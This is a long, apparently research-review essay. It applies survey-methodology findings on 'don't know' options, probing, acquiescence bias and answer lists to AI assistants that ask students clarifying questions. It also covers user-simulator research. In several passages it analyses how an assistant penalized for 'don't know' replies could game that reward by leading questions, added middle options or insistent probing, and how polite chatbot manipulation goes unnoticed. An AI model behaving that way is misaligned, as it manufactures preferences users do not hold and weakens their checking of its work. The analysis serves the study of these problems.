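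Self-esteem is a favourable case for leaving out the no-opinion filter, because nearly everyone has some idea of their own worth. There are few pseudo-opinions to remove, so a filter mostly lets people skip the question. Results might differ for a topic that many people have never thought about.

### An online experiment on eight political issues

Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, deliberately included such topics. In late 2022, after preregistering their hypotheses, they asked 4,810 American adults whether they supported or opposed eight policies. A random half saw a "don't know" option. Everyone also answered five factual questions about politics, so the researchers could separate people who knew a lot from those who knew little.

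When offered a no-opinion option, people gave no opinion 15% of the time. They did so 38.5% of the time on the federal estate tax, which applies to large inheritances, and 20% of the time on the capital gains tax. On the other six issues, including abortion and the minimum wage, the rate was between about 6% and 13%. People who were offered the option but gave an opinion anyway were surer of their answers than people who weren't offered it, and the difference was largest on the estate tax.

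The overall balance of opinion hardly changed. Elkjær and Wlezien had predicted that people without an opinion would pick a side at random, which would bring the totals closer to an even split. Averaged over the eight issues, the shift in this direction was one percentage point, which could be due to chance. The clearest shift on a single issue was three points, on COVID vaccine mandates.

The changes were larger among people who had answered at most one of the factual questions correctly, 18% of the sample. Without the option, their opinions moved towards an even split by 10 points on the estate tax, 7.2 on abortion and 5.6 on an infrastructure bill. Well-informed people's opinions on these issues hardly moved. On the infrastructure bill and abortion, leaving out the option reversed which group appeared more supportive. But poorly informed people's opinions did not shift this way on three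 of the eight issues, including the capital gains tax, where "don't know" was common.

Elkjær and Wlezien used the shifts to estimate how many people were guessing. They assumed that people who say "don't know" to save effort have the same opinions on average as people who answer, and that the others who say "don't know" pick a side at random when they don't have that option. On these assumptions, 37% of the people who would have said "don't know" were guessing. The figure was 73% among poorly informed people and 4% among well-informed ones.

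Answers to a question about the estate tax suggest that guesses may not be entirely random. Among poorly informed people who were offered a "don't know" option, 56% chose it, and 39% of the rest wanted to keep the tax. If the 56% had each tossed a coin instead, support for keeping the tax would have risen to about 45%. Support was close to 50% among poorly informed people who weren't offered the option. The difference may be due to chance, since each group had only about 430 poorly informed people, but some of them may have taken a cue from the question.

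In *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions*, Best and McDermott (2011) found stronger evidence of such cues when they studied opinions on the USA Patriot Act, an American security law that many people had heard of but few knew much about. Opinions varied greatly with the wording of the question, the information in it and the response options. They attribute this to uninformed people searching the question for clues to an answer. If so, these people's answers are manufactured in the sense used here, even though the law is real.

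Elkjær and Wlezien also repeated three of the questions later in the survey and switched who saw the "don't know" option, so people who had seen it before no longer did. One participant, who had said "don't know" about the estate tax a few pages earlier and had learned nothing since, wrote to them, "I had no idea at all what to answer on that one".

### How both results can hold

Only some of the people who say "don't know" would guess if they didn't have that option, and their guesses barely change an average over all respondents. Suppose people with an opinion give the same answer in two interviews 80% of the time, and people who guess do so 50% of the time. If 15% of people would say "don't know" and 37% of those guess without that option, then between 5% and 6% of all answers are guesses. This lowers the overall agreement from 80% to just over 78%. A researcher would need about 9,500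 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this drop.

The drop is much larger among poorly informed people asked about the estate tax. If 56% would say "don't know" and 73% of those guess instead, about 41% of the answers are guesses and agreement falls to 68%. Krosnick and colleagues found that leaving out the no-opinion option did not reduce quality, but that is compatible with a serious loss for some people on some questions.

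When a survey leaves out the "don't know" option, people with no opinion can still say "don't know" to an interviewer, but online they lose almost any way to avoid answering. In a large collection of mostly telephone polls that Elkjær and Wlezien cite, the median share of "don't know" replies that interviewers hadn't offered was about 4%. Their own online participants were told they could skip any question, but those without the "don't know" option skipped only 10 of 19,240 questions. Pew Research Center's *How adding a ‘Don’t know’ response option can affect cross-national survey results* also reports that people skip questions much less online than with an interviewer.

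An assistant can resemble either kind of survey. If it asks an open question and the student types a reply, the student can easily say "don't know", as in an interview. If it shows two buttons labelled "formal" and "chatty", the student is in much the same position as the online participants, even with a text box underneath.

The two studies support offering a "don't know" option on some questions and omitting it on others. Omitting it recovers mostly real opinions when most people already have a view, but many of the extra answers are guesses when few people have thought about the matter. A developer who applies the same penalty to every question ignores this difference, even though the student may have firm views on the essay's length and none on its citation style.

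### Questions with a right answer

Researchers can check an answer to a factual question, which they can't do with a person's opinion on whether to keep the estate tax. So they have asked people who said "don't know" to factual questions to guess, and counted how many were right. If these people had been hiding knowledge, they should do better than chance.

The political scientist Jeffery Mondak argues that "don't know" answers hide knowledge, because some people are more willing to guess than others. He therefore recommends leaving out the option, as test designers in education do. Miller and Orr (2008), in *Experimenting with a 'Third Way' in Political Knowledge Estimation*, also favour this approach. They found that people appeared more knowledgeable without the option and concluded that leaving it out removes psychological influences on who answers.

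But scores also rise when people guess blindly. If 30 people say "don't know" to a question with three possible answers and then have to guess, about 10 will be right by luck.

Sturgis, Allum and Smith (2008), in *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys*, avoided this problem by comparing guesses with chance. They offered people a "don't know" option, then asked those who chose it for their best guess. The guesses were statistically no better than chance, so there was little evidence that these people had hidden knowledge, even enough to rule out a wrong answer.

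Robert Luskin and John Bullock reached a similar conclusion in 2011 from a randomized experiment with live interviews. Brown and Pope (2021), in *Mechanical Turk and the “Don’t Know” Option*, repeated the experiment on three online platforms and got the same result on two. On the third, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, workers did answer "don't know" to questions they knew something about. Brown and Pope attribute this to attention checks and other quality controls, which had conditioned the workers to avoid mistakes.

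A "don't know" can therefore mean different things on different platforms. A developer might test an assistant on paid online workers before releasing it. If the workers say "don't know" to avoid answers that might count against them, pressing them will reveal more hidden answers than pressing ordinary users would. The developer may then penalize "don't know" too heavily.

On most platforms, few people who know a fact seem to answer "don't know". *Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting* puts the figure at roughly 3% of those who know the fact, based on several earlier studies. If 60 out of 100 people know a fact and 20 of the 100 say "don't know", then about two of those 20 know it and about 18 don't.

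Wrong guesses can also do more harm than random noise. In *A Measurement Gap*, Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2023) found experimentally that common features of factual questions in commercial polls inflated the difference in beliefs between supporters of different parties by 40%, partly because people who didn't know gave an answer anyway. Random guesses should have made the two sides look more alike, so many people apparently guessed what suited their party.

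These experiments are an imperfect guide to preferences. A person who has never learned a senator's name can't work it out by thinking harder, but a student who has never considered tone can think about the teacher and the subject and reach a reasonable preference. Pressing people may therefore recover or create worthwhile preferences more often than it recovers correct facts. But an invented preference, unlike a wrong fact, can't be checked later. People may also say "don't know" to a factual question because they fear a mistake, which is less of a worry with questions of taste.

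### Asking again after a "don't know"

An assistant that presses after a "don't know" behaves like an interviewer who uses a probe, a follow-up question meant to get a substantive answer. Kuha, Butt and colleagues (2017) tested probes with 4,470 people in Bulgaria, Hungary and Portugal in *The Effect of Probing “Don’t Know” Responses on Measurement Quality and Nonresponse*. Interviewers asked eight questions about poverty and welfare. Three asked for estimates, such as how many of every 100 working-age people were unemployed, and five asked whether people agreed with claims, for example that employees often pretend to be sick.

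In a random quarter of the sample, interviewers accepted "don't know" and moved on. With everyone else, they prompted once per question after a "don't know", saying they were interested in the person's views, asking for the answer closest to what the person thought, and repeating the question. About half of the "don't know" replies they prompted turned into answers.

Kuha and colleagues assessed the answers people gave after a probe by examining how well each person's answers to related questions fitted together. Someone who believes that people abuse the welfare system should tend to agree both that many people get benefits they aren't entitled to and that employees pretend to be sick. If this connection is weaker for answers given after a probe, those answers are poorer measures of the person's attitude. Simply comparing them with answers that people gave at once wouldn't show whether either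 set was inaccurate, because people who need a probe may hold different views. The statistical model also allowed for that possibility.

Kuha and colleagues found that answers given after probing were often poorer measures, and that the problem was worse for attitudes than for estimates. This casts some doubt on the idea that pressing works better for preferences than for facts, although the estimates didn't test knowledge because the interviewers wanted people's impressions. They advise against probing when the questions and respondents are like those in their study.

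An earlier Dutch experiment was more favourable to probing. In *Emulating Interviewers in an Online Survey*, de Leeuw, Hox and Scherpenzeel (2011) asked panel members, by telephone or on the web, six yes-or-no questions about whether medical researchers use embryos for various purposes. A random half of each group had an explicit "don't know" option. After every "don't know", an interviewer or a pop-up box thanked the person, asked whether they leaned towards yes or no, and added that they could say if they really didn't know.

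The next table shows the results. The reliability figures measure how consistent the six answers are with one another, with 1 being perfect, and include only people who answered all six.

| Group | "Don't know" replies per person, before and after the probe | People who answered all six, before and after | Reliability, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone, no option | 0.29 → 0.12 | 492 → 565 | 0.447 → 0.439 |
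| Telephone, with option | 0.91 → 0.28 | 231 → 479 | 0.558 → 0.493 |
| Web, no option | 0.05 → 0.02 | 549 → 564 | 0.737 → 0.744 |
| Web, with option | 1.32 → 0.51 | 475 → 892 | 0.686 → 0.657 |

De Leeuw and colleagues conclude that the friendly probe got more answers without causing more guessing, because reliability hardly changed. That holds for the two groups without a "don't know" option, but the probe added few people there. In the two groups with the option, the probe roughly doubled the number of complete sets of answers, and reliability fell by 0.065 on the telephone and 0.029 on the web. These drops are small, but the figures combine the people the probe added with those who had answered everything without it, which can hide a larger drop among the added people.

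This kind of reliability can also be high when the answers are poor. Someone who says yes to all six questions to get rid of the pop-up gives perfectly consistent answers, which can even raise the figure. De Leeuw and colleagues had good reason to be pleased with the number of answers, but checking those answers against the facts would have been a better test of their accuracy.

The gentler wording may also explain part of the difference between the two studies. People in the Dutch study were invited to confirm that they really didn't know, whereas unsure people in the study by Kuha and colleagues were asked for the closest answer. An assistant could adopt the Dutch wording by asking, "Do you lean towards formal or chatty, or do you really not mind?" A student could then state a faint preference or, without one, decline again.

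A penalty on "don't know" would favour the more insistent wording if it got fewer refusals. Survey managers who judge designs by counting missing answers have the same incentive. *Handling Do-Not-Know Answers* (2016) compares several web survey designs. The one with the fewest missing answers had no "don't know" option, let people skip questions and followed each skip with a polite probe. But the count would have been just as low if those who answered after the probe had picked at random.

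The closest human parallel to an assistant penalized for "don't know" replies is an interviewer whose supervisor judges them by missing answers. Such an interviewer could get fewer missing answers by explaining a question better, pressing people harder or writing down an answer the person didn't quite give. *The Effects of Differential Interviewer Incentives on a Field Data Collection Effort* tested a related but less direct incentive, a cash bonus for each completed interview. Higher bonuses did not increase interviewers' effort or the public's cooperation.

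This is weak reassurance about assistants, because interviewers may ignore a bonus that seems too small for the trouble, or may already be doing what they can. Training responds even to a reward difference of 0.1 over thousands of conversations, so an assistant can get into the habit of using a slightly more insistent phrase.

### "Neither" as a hidden "don't know"

People can also avoid saying "don't know" by choosing the middle of a scale. Someone who has no opinion of the European Commission can truthfully say they are neither satisfied nor dissatisfied with it. This counts as a substantive answer, and researchers usually treat it as a moderate opinion.

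*Middle alternatives revisited*, by Sturgis, Roberts and Smith, reports a 2008 survey of 3,113 people in Britain. Each person answered one question, about the European Commission, nanotechnology or genetically modified food. Interviewers then asked everyone who had chosen "neither" whether they had no real opinion on the issue or an opinion that was right in the middle. People who meant something else explained in their own words, and the researchers classified these explanations.

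| Topic | Meant "no opinion" | Had an opinion in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 79% | 18% |
| Nanotechnology | 84% | 13% |
| Genetically modified food | 69% | 26% |

The hidden replies can substantially change the picture of public opinion. Of the 1,029 people who answered about the European Commission, 294 said "don't know" and 312 chose "neither". If 79% of those who chose "neither" had no opinion, the share with no opinion rises from 29% to just over half. The researchers chose obscure topics, so the proportions would probably be lower for more familiar ones. The follow-up question may also overstate them, because a tired person could choose "I don't really have an opinion" to avoid further questions.

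Offering an explicit "don't know" option did not solve the problem. In a second survey, the researchers offered it to a random half of respondents on two of the topics. It raised the share saying "don't know" about the European Commission by 7 percentage points, but the extra replies came from people who would otherwise have taken a side. On both topics, the share choosing "neither" stayed the same, as did the proportion of that group who had no opinion.

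Embarrassment may explain why. On all three topics, people who chose "neither" and later said they had no opinion tended to report more interest in politics or science than people who said "don't know" at once, although the difference was not quite significant for nanotechnology. Satisficing theory predicts the opposite, since interested people should be more willing to make an effort. As with the invented policies in Britain, interested people may feel obliged to have a view, and choosing "neither" lets them avoid admitting that they don't.

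Pressing people who choose the middle option to pick a side doesn't necessarily help either. Sturgis, Roberts and Smith describe a 2009 study in which Neil Malhotra, Krosnick and Randall Thomas asked people in the middle which way they leaned. The extra answers did not significantly improve how well the scale predicted related measures, and grouping those who reported a lean with people who had mildly favoured that side from the start made the predictions worse. Those who reported a lean may have had a balanced opinion or none at all.

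An assistant that asks "Formal, neutral or chatty?" may run into the same problem. A student without a preference can say "neutral", and a program that penalizes "don't know" will count this as a success. The assistant can therefore reduce its penalty by adding a middle option, without learning more about what the student wants. It could ask whether the student wants a tone in between or doesn't mind, but a student who doesn't mind would then give the reply the penalty was meant to remove.

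## Agreement, suggested answers and reduced scrutiny

An assistant can also get fewer "don't know" replies by suggesting an answer. If it asks "You'd prefer a formal tone, right?", a student with no preference can just say yes. Survey researchers have measured how readily people agree with suggestions like this. A 2026 experiment with an AI assistant tested whether people who have answered its questions check its work less carefully.

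### How researchers measure agreement

Researchers measure acquiescence bias by writing a statement and its opposite and showing each to a random half of the respondents. If answers reflected only people's views, the share who agree with the statement would match the share who disagree with its opposite.

Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, describe an experiment by Schuman and Presser in which two groups heard opposite statements. One group heard that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and 59.6% agreed. The other group heard that social conditions are more to blame, and only 43.2% disagreed. If the remaining 56.8% agreed, the two shares agreeing add up to 116%, so at least 16% of people would have agreed with whichever statement they heard.

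Hill and Roberts, in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023, corrected in 2025), used the same method on 53 questions about conspiracy theories, rumours and political facts in the United States and China. For example, some respondents judged the statement "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump", and others judged "Pope Francis DID NOT endorse Donald Trump". On all but one question, more people seemed to believe the original claim when they could express the belief by agreeing. When asked whether the FBI director had alerted Congress to new emails on Hillary Clinton's server in October 2016, 64% seemed to believe it with the original wording and 22% with the reversed wording. The figures were 24% and 12% for the claim that ordinary people sometimes need to be a little violent to make sure votes are counted correctly.

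Hill and Roberts also propose correcting for agreement bias by averaging the results from the original and reversed wordings. If b is the true share of believers and d is the bias towards agreement, the original wording gives b + d and the reversed wording gives b - d, so the average is b and half the gap is d. For the FBI question, b is 43% and d is 21 points.

The correction assumes that the pull is equally strong in both wordings and that nothing else differs between them. This is doubtful when the reversed statement contains a "not". *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer, 2005) cites an experiment in which people judged whether simple statements about numbers were true or false. They misjudged 35% of the statements with a "not" and 2% of those without. Suppose 80% of people believe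 a claim, and 10% overlook the "not" in its opposite. Only 74% will then seem to believe the claim in the reversed wording, which looks like acquiescence. If 20% believe it, the reversed wording gives 26%, which hides acquiescence. *Reversed Item Bias* (Weijters) treats carelessness as a separate cause of gaps between the two wordings, along with acquiescence and confirmation bias.

The size of the gap also depends on who answers. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, repeated part of the study in August 2025. The average gap was 15 points in the original survey, 12 points when they used the same online platform again, and only 5 points on a panel with better checks on its members. Once the researchers corrected a coding error, the original data also seemed to show that people with postgraduate degrees agreed most readily. This pattern disappeared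 on the better panel, and Cruz and colleagues attribute it to inattentive and fraudulent respondents.

Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) also reports that removing bogus respondents reduced most of the errors it measured, though no method removed them all. Pew measured acquiescence as the share of people who said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions. Someone answering by coin toss would do so about 15% of the time, so this measure can pick up random answers as well as a tendency to agree.

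### Why people agree

According to Saris and colleagues, more than a hundred studies have found that some people agree with almost any statement. They describe three explanations, all with some support. The first is that some people are polite by temperament and like to avoid friction. The second is that people may assume the researcher believes the statement, and those who feel they have lower status defer to the researcher. The third, called satisficing, is that people tend to look for reasons why a statement is true before reasons why it is false, and those who want to save effort stop early.

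The explanations imply different patterns of agreement. A polite student would agree with the assistant's suggestions throughout the conversation. A deferential one would agree mainly when the assistant seems to know more, for instance about what teachers like. A student saving effort would agree more when the question is hard or the conversation has gone on too long.

Researchers have often looked to education to explain acquiescence. Schuman and Scott (1988), in *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments*, analysed a question from a large American survey. Half the respondents said whether they agreed that most men are better suited emotionally for politics than most women. The other half chose one of three answers: men are better suited, both are equally suited, or women are better suited. The table shows the percentage who said men were better suited.

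| Years of schooling | Agreed, 1974 | Chose it from three answers, 1974 | Agreed, 1982 | Chose it from three answers, 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 12 | 56.6 | 33.3 | 54.5 | 32.7 |
| 12 | 44.5 | 37.5 | 36.7 | 22.2 |
| Over 12 | 38.7 | 28.1 | 24.3 | 19.9 |
| Everyone | 47.0 | 33.1 | 37.7 | 24.4 |

The wording made a difference of 22 to 23 points among people with the least schooling, compared with 11 points in 1974 and 4 in 1982 among those with the most. The variation between groups could be due to chance in 1974, but it was significant in 1982. A larger effect among less educated people fits satisficing, because the question may have taken them more effort, but it fits deference equally well. The better panel in 2025 showed no relationship between schooling and the effect of the wording, which is a problem for both explanations unless attentive panel members differ from the general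 public in this respect.

### What a direct choice fixes

The usual remedy is to replace the agree/disagree statement with a direct question whose answers name the possible views. Saris and colleagues compared the two formats in two Dutch surveys and found that answers to agree/disagree questions were less reliable. Earlier comparisons had produced mixed results.

Direct questions avoid an extra step. If the assistant says "You'd prefer a formal tone, right?", the student has to decide how formal the essay should be and then translate this into yes or no. A "no" could mean that the student wants a chatty essay, a slightly less formal one or an even more formal one, whereas the answer to "How formal should it be?" would show which. Saris and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity of "no" with a man who disagrees with "I like my wife" because he loves her.

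But a direct question doesn't give an opinion to a student who has none. Saris and colleagues point out that people may agree most readily when they have no real view, and that they might answer a direct question at random. In the example of the 100 students, all 30 without a preference went along with "formal". If they had chosen at random between "formal" and "chatty", about 15 would have picked each. The total would be less lopsided but would still include 30 pseudo-opinions. These may even be harder to find, because a developer can catch people who agree with everything by reversing the wording.

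Correcting the data afterwards is not a reliable alternative. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026), which reports 160 tests, found that acquiescence can severely distort the measured relationship between two traits and even make a positive relationship look negative. The results also depended on the correction method.

### What the list of answers leaves out

The options in a direct choice also influence the answer. In another experiment that Kalton and Schuman describe, Schuman and Presser asked people what they would most prefer in a job. Some chose from a card with five options, and others answered in their own words. With the card, 59.1% chose important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment, and 17.2% chose chances for advancement. Among those who answered in their own words, 21.3% gave an answer similar to the first and 1.8% gave one similar to the second. Nearly 60%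 of the open answers matched nothing on the card, such as pleasant work or good conditions, but only 1% of the people who had the card gave an answer that wasn't on it.

People evidently choose from the options offered, even when those options omit what they would have said. An assistant that asks a student whether an essay should be "formal or chatty" may therefore never learn that the student wanted it to be funny. Training with simulated users who answer only multiple-choice questions, as one of the simulated users in PPP does, could make such omissions more common.

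Open questions can also miss things that matter to people. *Other Problems with Polls* cites a survey in which 61.5% chose "to think for themselves" from a list of the most important things for children to learn, while only 4.6% mentioned it unprompted. Some people may have chosen it because it sounded good, but others may have already cared about it and needed a reminder. Schuman and Presser found indirect evidence that closed questions sometimes classify people more accurately than open ones.

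According to Kalton and Schuman, naming a real alternative in a question often changes the answers a lot, while changing "Do you favour X?" to "Do you favour or oppose X?" generally makes little difference. So "Do you want a formal or a chatty tone?" may get quite different answers from "Do you want a formal tone?". Adding only "or not" to the second question is probably not much of an improvement.

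Leaving out a middle option also has a large effect. When researchers explicitly offered one, the share of people taking a neutral position rose by 10 to 20 percentage points in one series of experiments and by 15 to 49 in another. In the first series, the extra neutral answers came proportionately from both sides, so the balance between them stayed the same. The balance changed in two of the three relevant experiments in the second series, so leaving out a middle option can change which side appears to be ahead.

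The order of the options seems to matter less. Kalton and Schuman report a slight tendency to favour the first option in written lists. Results were less consistent when interviewers read the options aloud. People favoured the last option in some studies, order made almost no difference in others, and the first option gained about 2 points in one set of four simple questions. The options in these surveys were short, and order could matter more when an assistant shows two long sample openings and the student reads only the first carefully.

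### What this suggests about assistants

None of these surveys involved an AI assistant, so any conclusion about assistants is an inference. The best-supported inference is that a student with no view on tone is more likely to end up with "formal" if the assistant asks "You'd prefer a formal tone, right?" than if it asks "Formal or chatty?" All three explanations of acquiescence predict this.

The size of the effect is much harder to infer. The survey results range from 5 points on a well-run panel to more than 40 on particular questions. Students have a reason to think about the answer because they must hand in the essay, but they may also see the assistant as an expert on essays and defer to it more than they would to a pollster.

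The claim that "formal or chatty?" needs a third option, "either is fine", is also an inference. The neutral answers in the surveys mostly concerned public issues, and having a neutral opinion on a policy differs from being happy with either of two essays. But if even 10% of students would choose "either is fine" when offered it, an assistant that leaves it out will record a preference for each of those students. A penalty on "don't care" replies encourages the assistant to leave the option out.

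Assistants that make one suggestion after another may also settle on an answer because of a single careless yes. Kalton and Schuman describe telephone interviews in which people said whether their family income was above a series of amounts. When the interviewer started at $5,000 and went up until the person said no, 37.5% reported an income of $15,000 or more. When the interviewer started at $25,000 and went down until the person said yes, 63.7% did. One careless yes was enough to settle the answer in the second version, while in the first it usually took several to reach a high income. An assistant that proposes "formal", then "neutral", then "chatty" until the student agrees would work like the second version. People can look up their income, so the effect on a vague preference could be at least as large.

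### Less checking after good questions

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested how an AI assistant's clarifying questions affect what people do with its answer. Each of 180 people recruited online worked through three everyday decisions with the assistant, such as buying a car or planning a trip. The assistant gave half the participants its recommendation immediately. It first asked the others two questions about their preferences, each with two possible answers.

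Each decision had three parts, each with a fixed requirement and an open preference. Someone choosing a smart lock, for example, needed it installed within a week but could install it themselves or have someone else do it. The researchers prepared the recommendations in advance, with one paragraph for each part. If the assistant had asked about a part, the paragraph followed the participant's answer. Otherwise, the program chose one of the two options at random.

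One of the three recommendations met every requirement, and the other two each broke one. A faulty recommendation might respect a participant's wish to install the lock but include one that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could find the fault by comparing the text with the list of requirements on the screen. They then either accepted the recommendation unchanged or marked paragraphs they wanted to change and wrote a request.

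People who had answered questions accepted 60% of the recommendations unchanged, compared with 46% for the others. They accepted more of both the correct recommendations (76% vs. 61%) and the faulty ones (52% vs. 39%). They also spent less time reviewing each recommendation, an average of 55.0 seconds rather than 80.7. A few very slow readers may have inflated this difference, since the reduction is 23% rather than 32% in a statistical model that gives them less weight.

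The higher acceptance is not bad in itself. Requests for changes based on personal taste fell from 19% to 11% because the recommendations followed people's stated preferences. People who had answered questions also distinguished correct from faulty recommendations about as well as those who had not. They accepted correct ones more often than faulty ones by 24 points, compared with 22 points for those who had not answered questions. But they also accepted more faulty recommendations, and the location of the fault mattered.

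| Group and location of the fault | Accepted the faulty recommendation | Accepted the faulty paragraph | Named the fault in their request |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 39% | 57% | 38% |
| Questions, fault in a part they did not cover | 43% | 59% | 37% |
| Questions, fault in a part they covered | 60% | 72% | 23% |

Participants were clearly more likely to accept a faulty recommendation when the fault was in a part the assistant had asked them about. When the fault was in another part, they treated it much as they would have without any questions.

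Zheng and colleagues suggest two explanations. Answering a question may make people feel that the matter is settled, so they see less reason to check it. Or a paragraph that follows their own choice may look right at a glance. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the answers always shaped the paragraphs. Participants who had answered questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, although their trust in the assistant was not significantly higher.

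The questions were sound. Two researchers had picked the best of three candidates for each part, participants rated their usefulness at about 8 out of 10, and 91% agreed that they were relevant. The faults came from the recommendations, so even good questions can make people less careful. However, the decisions were hypothetical, and people may check more carefully when spending their own money.

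Participants chose one of two options, but the study did not test whether they already held that preference or would have chosen differently with different wording. We can therefore only infer what would happen to a student who says "formal" without meaning it. If people check less in the parts they have discussed, the student may be less likely to notice that the formal essay is unsuitable. The opposite is also possible, because the paragraphs in the experiment always respected what people had said they wanted, and the student may look more closely at an essay that obviously doesn't suit them.

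### Suggestions and later views

A suggestion can also change what people think after the conversation. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) cites experiments in which language models influenced people's opinions while helping them write, answering their searches or discussing an issue with them. People in these experiments had more to respond to than a single leading question, so the results show that such influence is possible, but not how strong it would be when an assistant suggests a tone.

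Qiu and colleagues are mainly concerned with what happens when a model then learns from the people it has influenced. In their mathematical model, each user has some independent evidence about an unknown quantity and also takes account of what the AI reports. The AI learns from the users, so its report already contains their evidence, but they treat it as independent and count their own evidence twice. The group is certain to settle on a wrong value if

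(number of users) × (how far the AI trusts each user) × (how far each user trusts the AI) > 1

With 100 users, this happens as soon as both kinds of trust exceed 0.1, where 1 means trusting another's belief as much as one's own.

Tone is a matter of taste, but the share of students who want a formal essay is a fact that a developer might try to estimate. An assistant would be in a similar loop if it suggested "formal", learned from the students who agreed and then suggested it more often. The evidence that this happens in practice is limited. Qiu and colleagues found that the variety of ideas in real users' messages sometimes fell after new GPT models were released, but in some cases it rose, and other things may have changed at the same time.

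Users may not notice mild steering. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral. Participants easily noticed invasions of privacy and obvious commercial bias, but they often missed flattery and politeness or considered them normal. The paper also cites an experiment on website design in which subtle manipulation more than doubled the number of people signing up for a dubious service, while aggressive tactics provoked a backlash. A suggested answer such as "You'd prefer a formal tone, right?" is polite and brief, so developers probably can't rely on complaints to learn its effect.

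Even a neutral question may influence what people think or do later. Previous research suggests that repeated exposure to conspiracy theories makes people more likely to believe them. *Do Survey Questions Spread Conspiracy Beliefs?* (Clifford and Sullivan, 2023) therefore examines whether researchers spread such theories by asking about them. A question can also change the answer to the next one in the same survey. Kalton and Schuman describe two cases, about abortion and driving standards, in which people answered a general question differently depending on whether a more specific one came first. They also warn that keeping a diary of spending or meals can change the behaviour it is meant to record.

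If an assistant asks a student about the tone of one essay and then about their writing style in general, the first answer may influence the second. A student who said "formal" just to move on might then describe themselves as a formal writer.

People can also become more careful when asked to. Kalton and Schuman report that Charles Cannell and his colleagues told survey respondents to take their time, gave them feedback on their answers and asked them to sign a promise to answer accurately. Together, these measures roughly tripled how often people checked outside records. Asking for a signed promise before every essay would be impractical, but an assistant could tell the student that "I don't mind" is a useful answer.

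## Whether simulated users and live reactions give the right signal

An assistant in training gets its reward from a simulated user's replies or real users' reactions. Either signal can discourage manufactured preferences only if it differs between manufactured and genuine ones. A simulated student would have to be able to say "formal" without meaning it, and the reward would have to fall when this happened. A real student would have to notice that the answer wasn't really theirs and show it in a way a program can detect.

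### Simulated users who stay too long

Language models tend to play cooperative users. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this "assistant bias". A model trained to be helpful keeps pursuing the task's goal when it plays the user, while a real person might get confused, lose trust in the assistant and leave. Developers who test with such simulators therefore count as successes some conversations that real users would have abandoned.

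Jeong and colleagues tested how well models can tell when people leave, using 735 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Each conversation had eight exchanges and represented one of eight kinds of disengagement. The models read each conversation one exchange at a time and judged after each one whether the user would continue or leave. Gemini 3 Flash picked the right exchange in 10.7% of the conversations, the small open model Qwen 3.5 9B in 4.4% and GPT 5.4 in 3.9%. Picking one of the eight exchanges at random would have been right 12.5% of the time.

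GPT 5.4 predicted an exit in 26% of the conversations, Qwen in 48% and Gemini in 59%, so the models did not simply assume that everyone stays, but they usually predicted the exit at the wrong point. The test is strict, because a prediction one exchange off counts as wrong, and people also leave for reasons that don't appear in the text, such as a ringing phone. The test also measures how well a model predicts an exit when asked directly, and the model may behave differently when playing a user.

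Jeong and colleagues then tried to make Qwen more like a user. They had it reflect on the same conversations from the user's side and the assistant's, and recorded the average difference in its internal activity. Adding this difference to the model's activity as it ran raised the share of predicted exits from 48% to as much as 67%. The share of correctly timed exits never exceeded 5.9%. At the strongest setting it fell back to 4.4%, and the model predicted many exits far too early. Making a simulated user leave more often is therefore much easier than making it leave at the right time.

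Both faults would distort a reward that falls when the user leaves. If the simulated user never leaves, the assistant is never penalized for asking too many questions. If the simulated user leaves more or less at random, the penalty follows good questions as often as bad ones. Each additional exchange then risks a penalty, so the assistant learns to keep conversations short.

Simulated users also behave differently from real ones while they stay in a conversation. Jeong and colleagues compared real students in maths tutoring conversations with students played by Qwen. Another language model labelled the messages, and the table gives the percentage that showed each behaviour.

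| Behaviour | Real students | Simulated students | Simulated students, strongest adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed doubt | 33.7 | 39.4 | 57.2 |
| Misunderstood something | 21.5 | 3.6 | 18.9 |
| Made a mistake | 9.7 | 12.7 | 24.7 |
| Asked for clarification | 37.1 | 75.1 | 73.2 |

The simulated students rarely misunderstood anything and asked for clarification twice as often as the real ones. The adjustment brought misunderstandings close to the real level but produced far too much doubt and too many mistakes. A larger model with a detailed profile of the student did better. On a five-point scale of similarity to the real conversations, Qwen scored 2.61 with basic instructions, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 3.73 when also given a profile and the length of the real messages.

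When an assistant asks about tone, a student might say "I don't know" because they misunderstood the question. If simulated students almost always understand it, the assistant has little opportunity to learn to reword it. Simulated students may also not show fatigue. In 100 longer conversations, Jeong and colleagues found that the internal activity associated with the user's role weakened as the exchanges went on. This measure is indirect, but it suggests that simulated users become more like assistants at the point when real users would be getting tired.

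### How instructions decide what indifference sounds like

A simulated user's reply when it has no preference depends on its instructions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called ADAPT, in which a household robot makes breakfast for a simulated person. The robot can ask about the person's hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or getting the drinks first. If the person is flexible, the simulator's instructions are to choose arbitrarily, but also to tell the robot that the person is usually flexible and which options would be acceptable.

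This simulator can produce an answer without a preference behind it. Suppose the robot asks whether the toast should be light or dark, and the person doesn't mind. The simulator might reply that light would be nice today, but that either is usually fine. The choice of "light" is then arbitrary and could depend on the wording of the question or the order of the options. If the simulator left out that either is usually fine, the reply would look exactly like a real preference to the robot.

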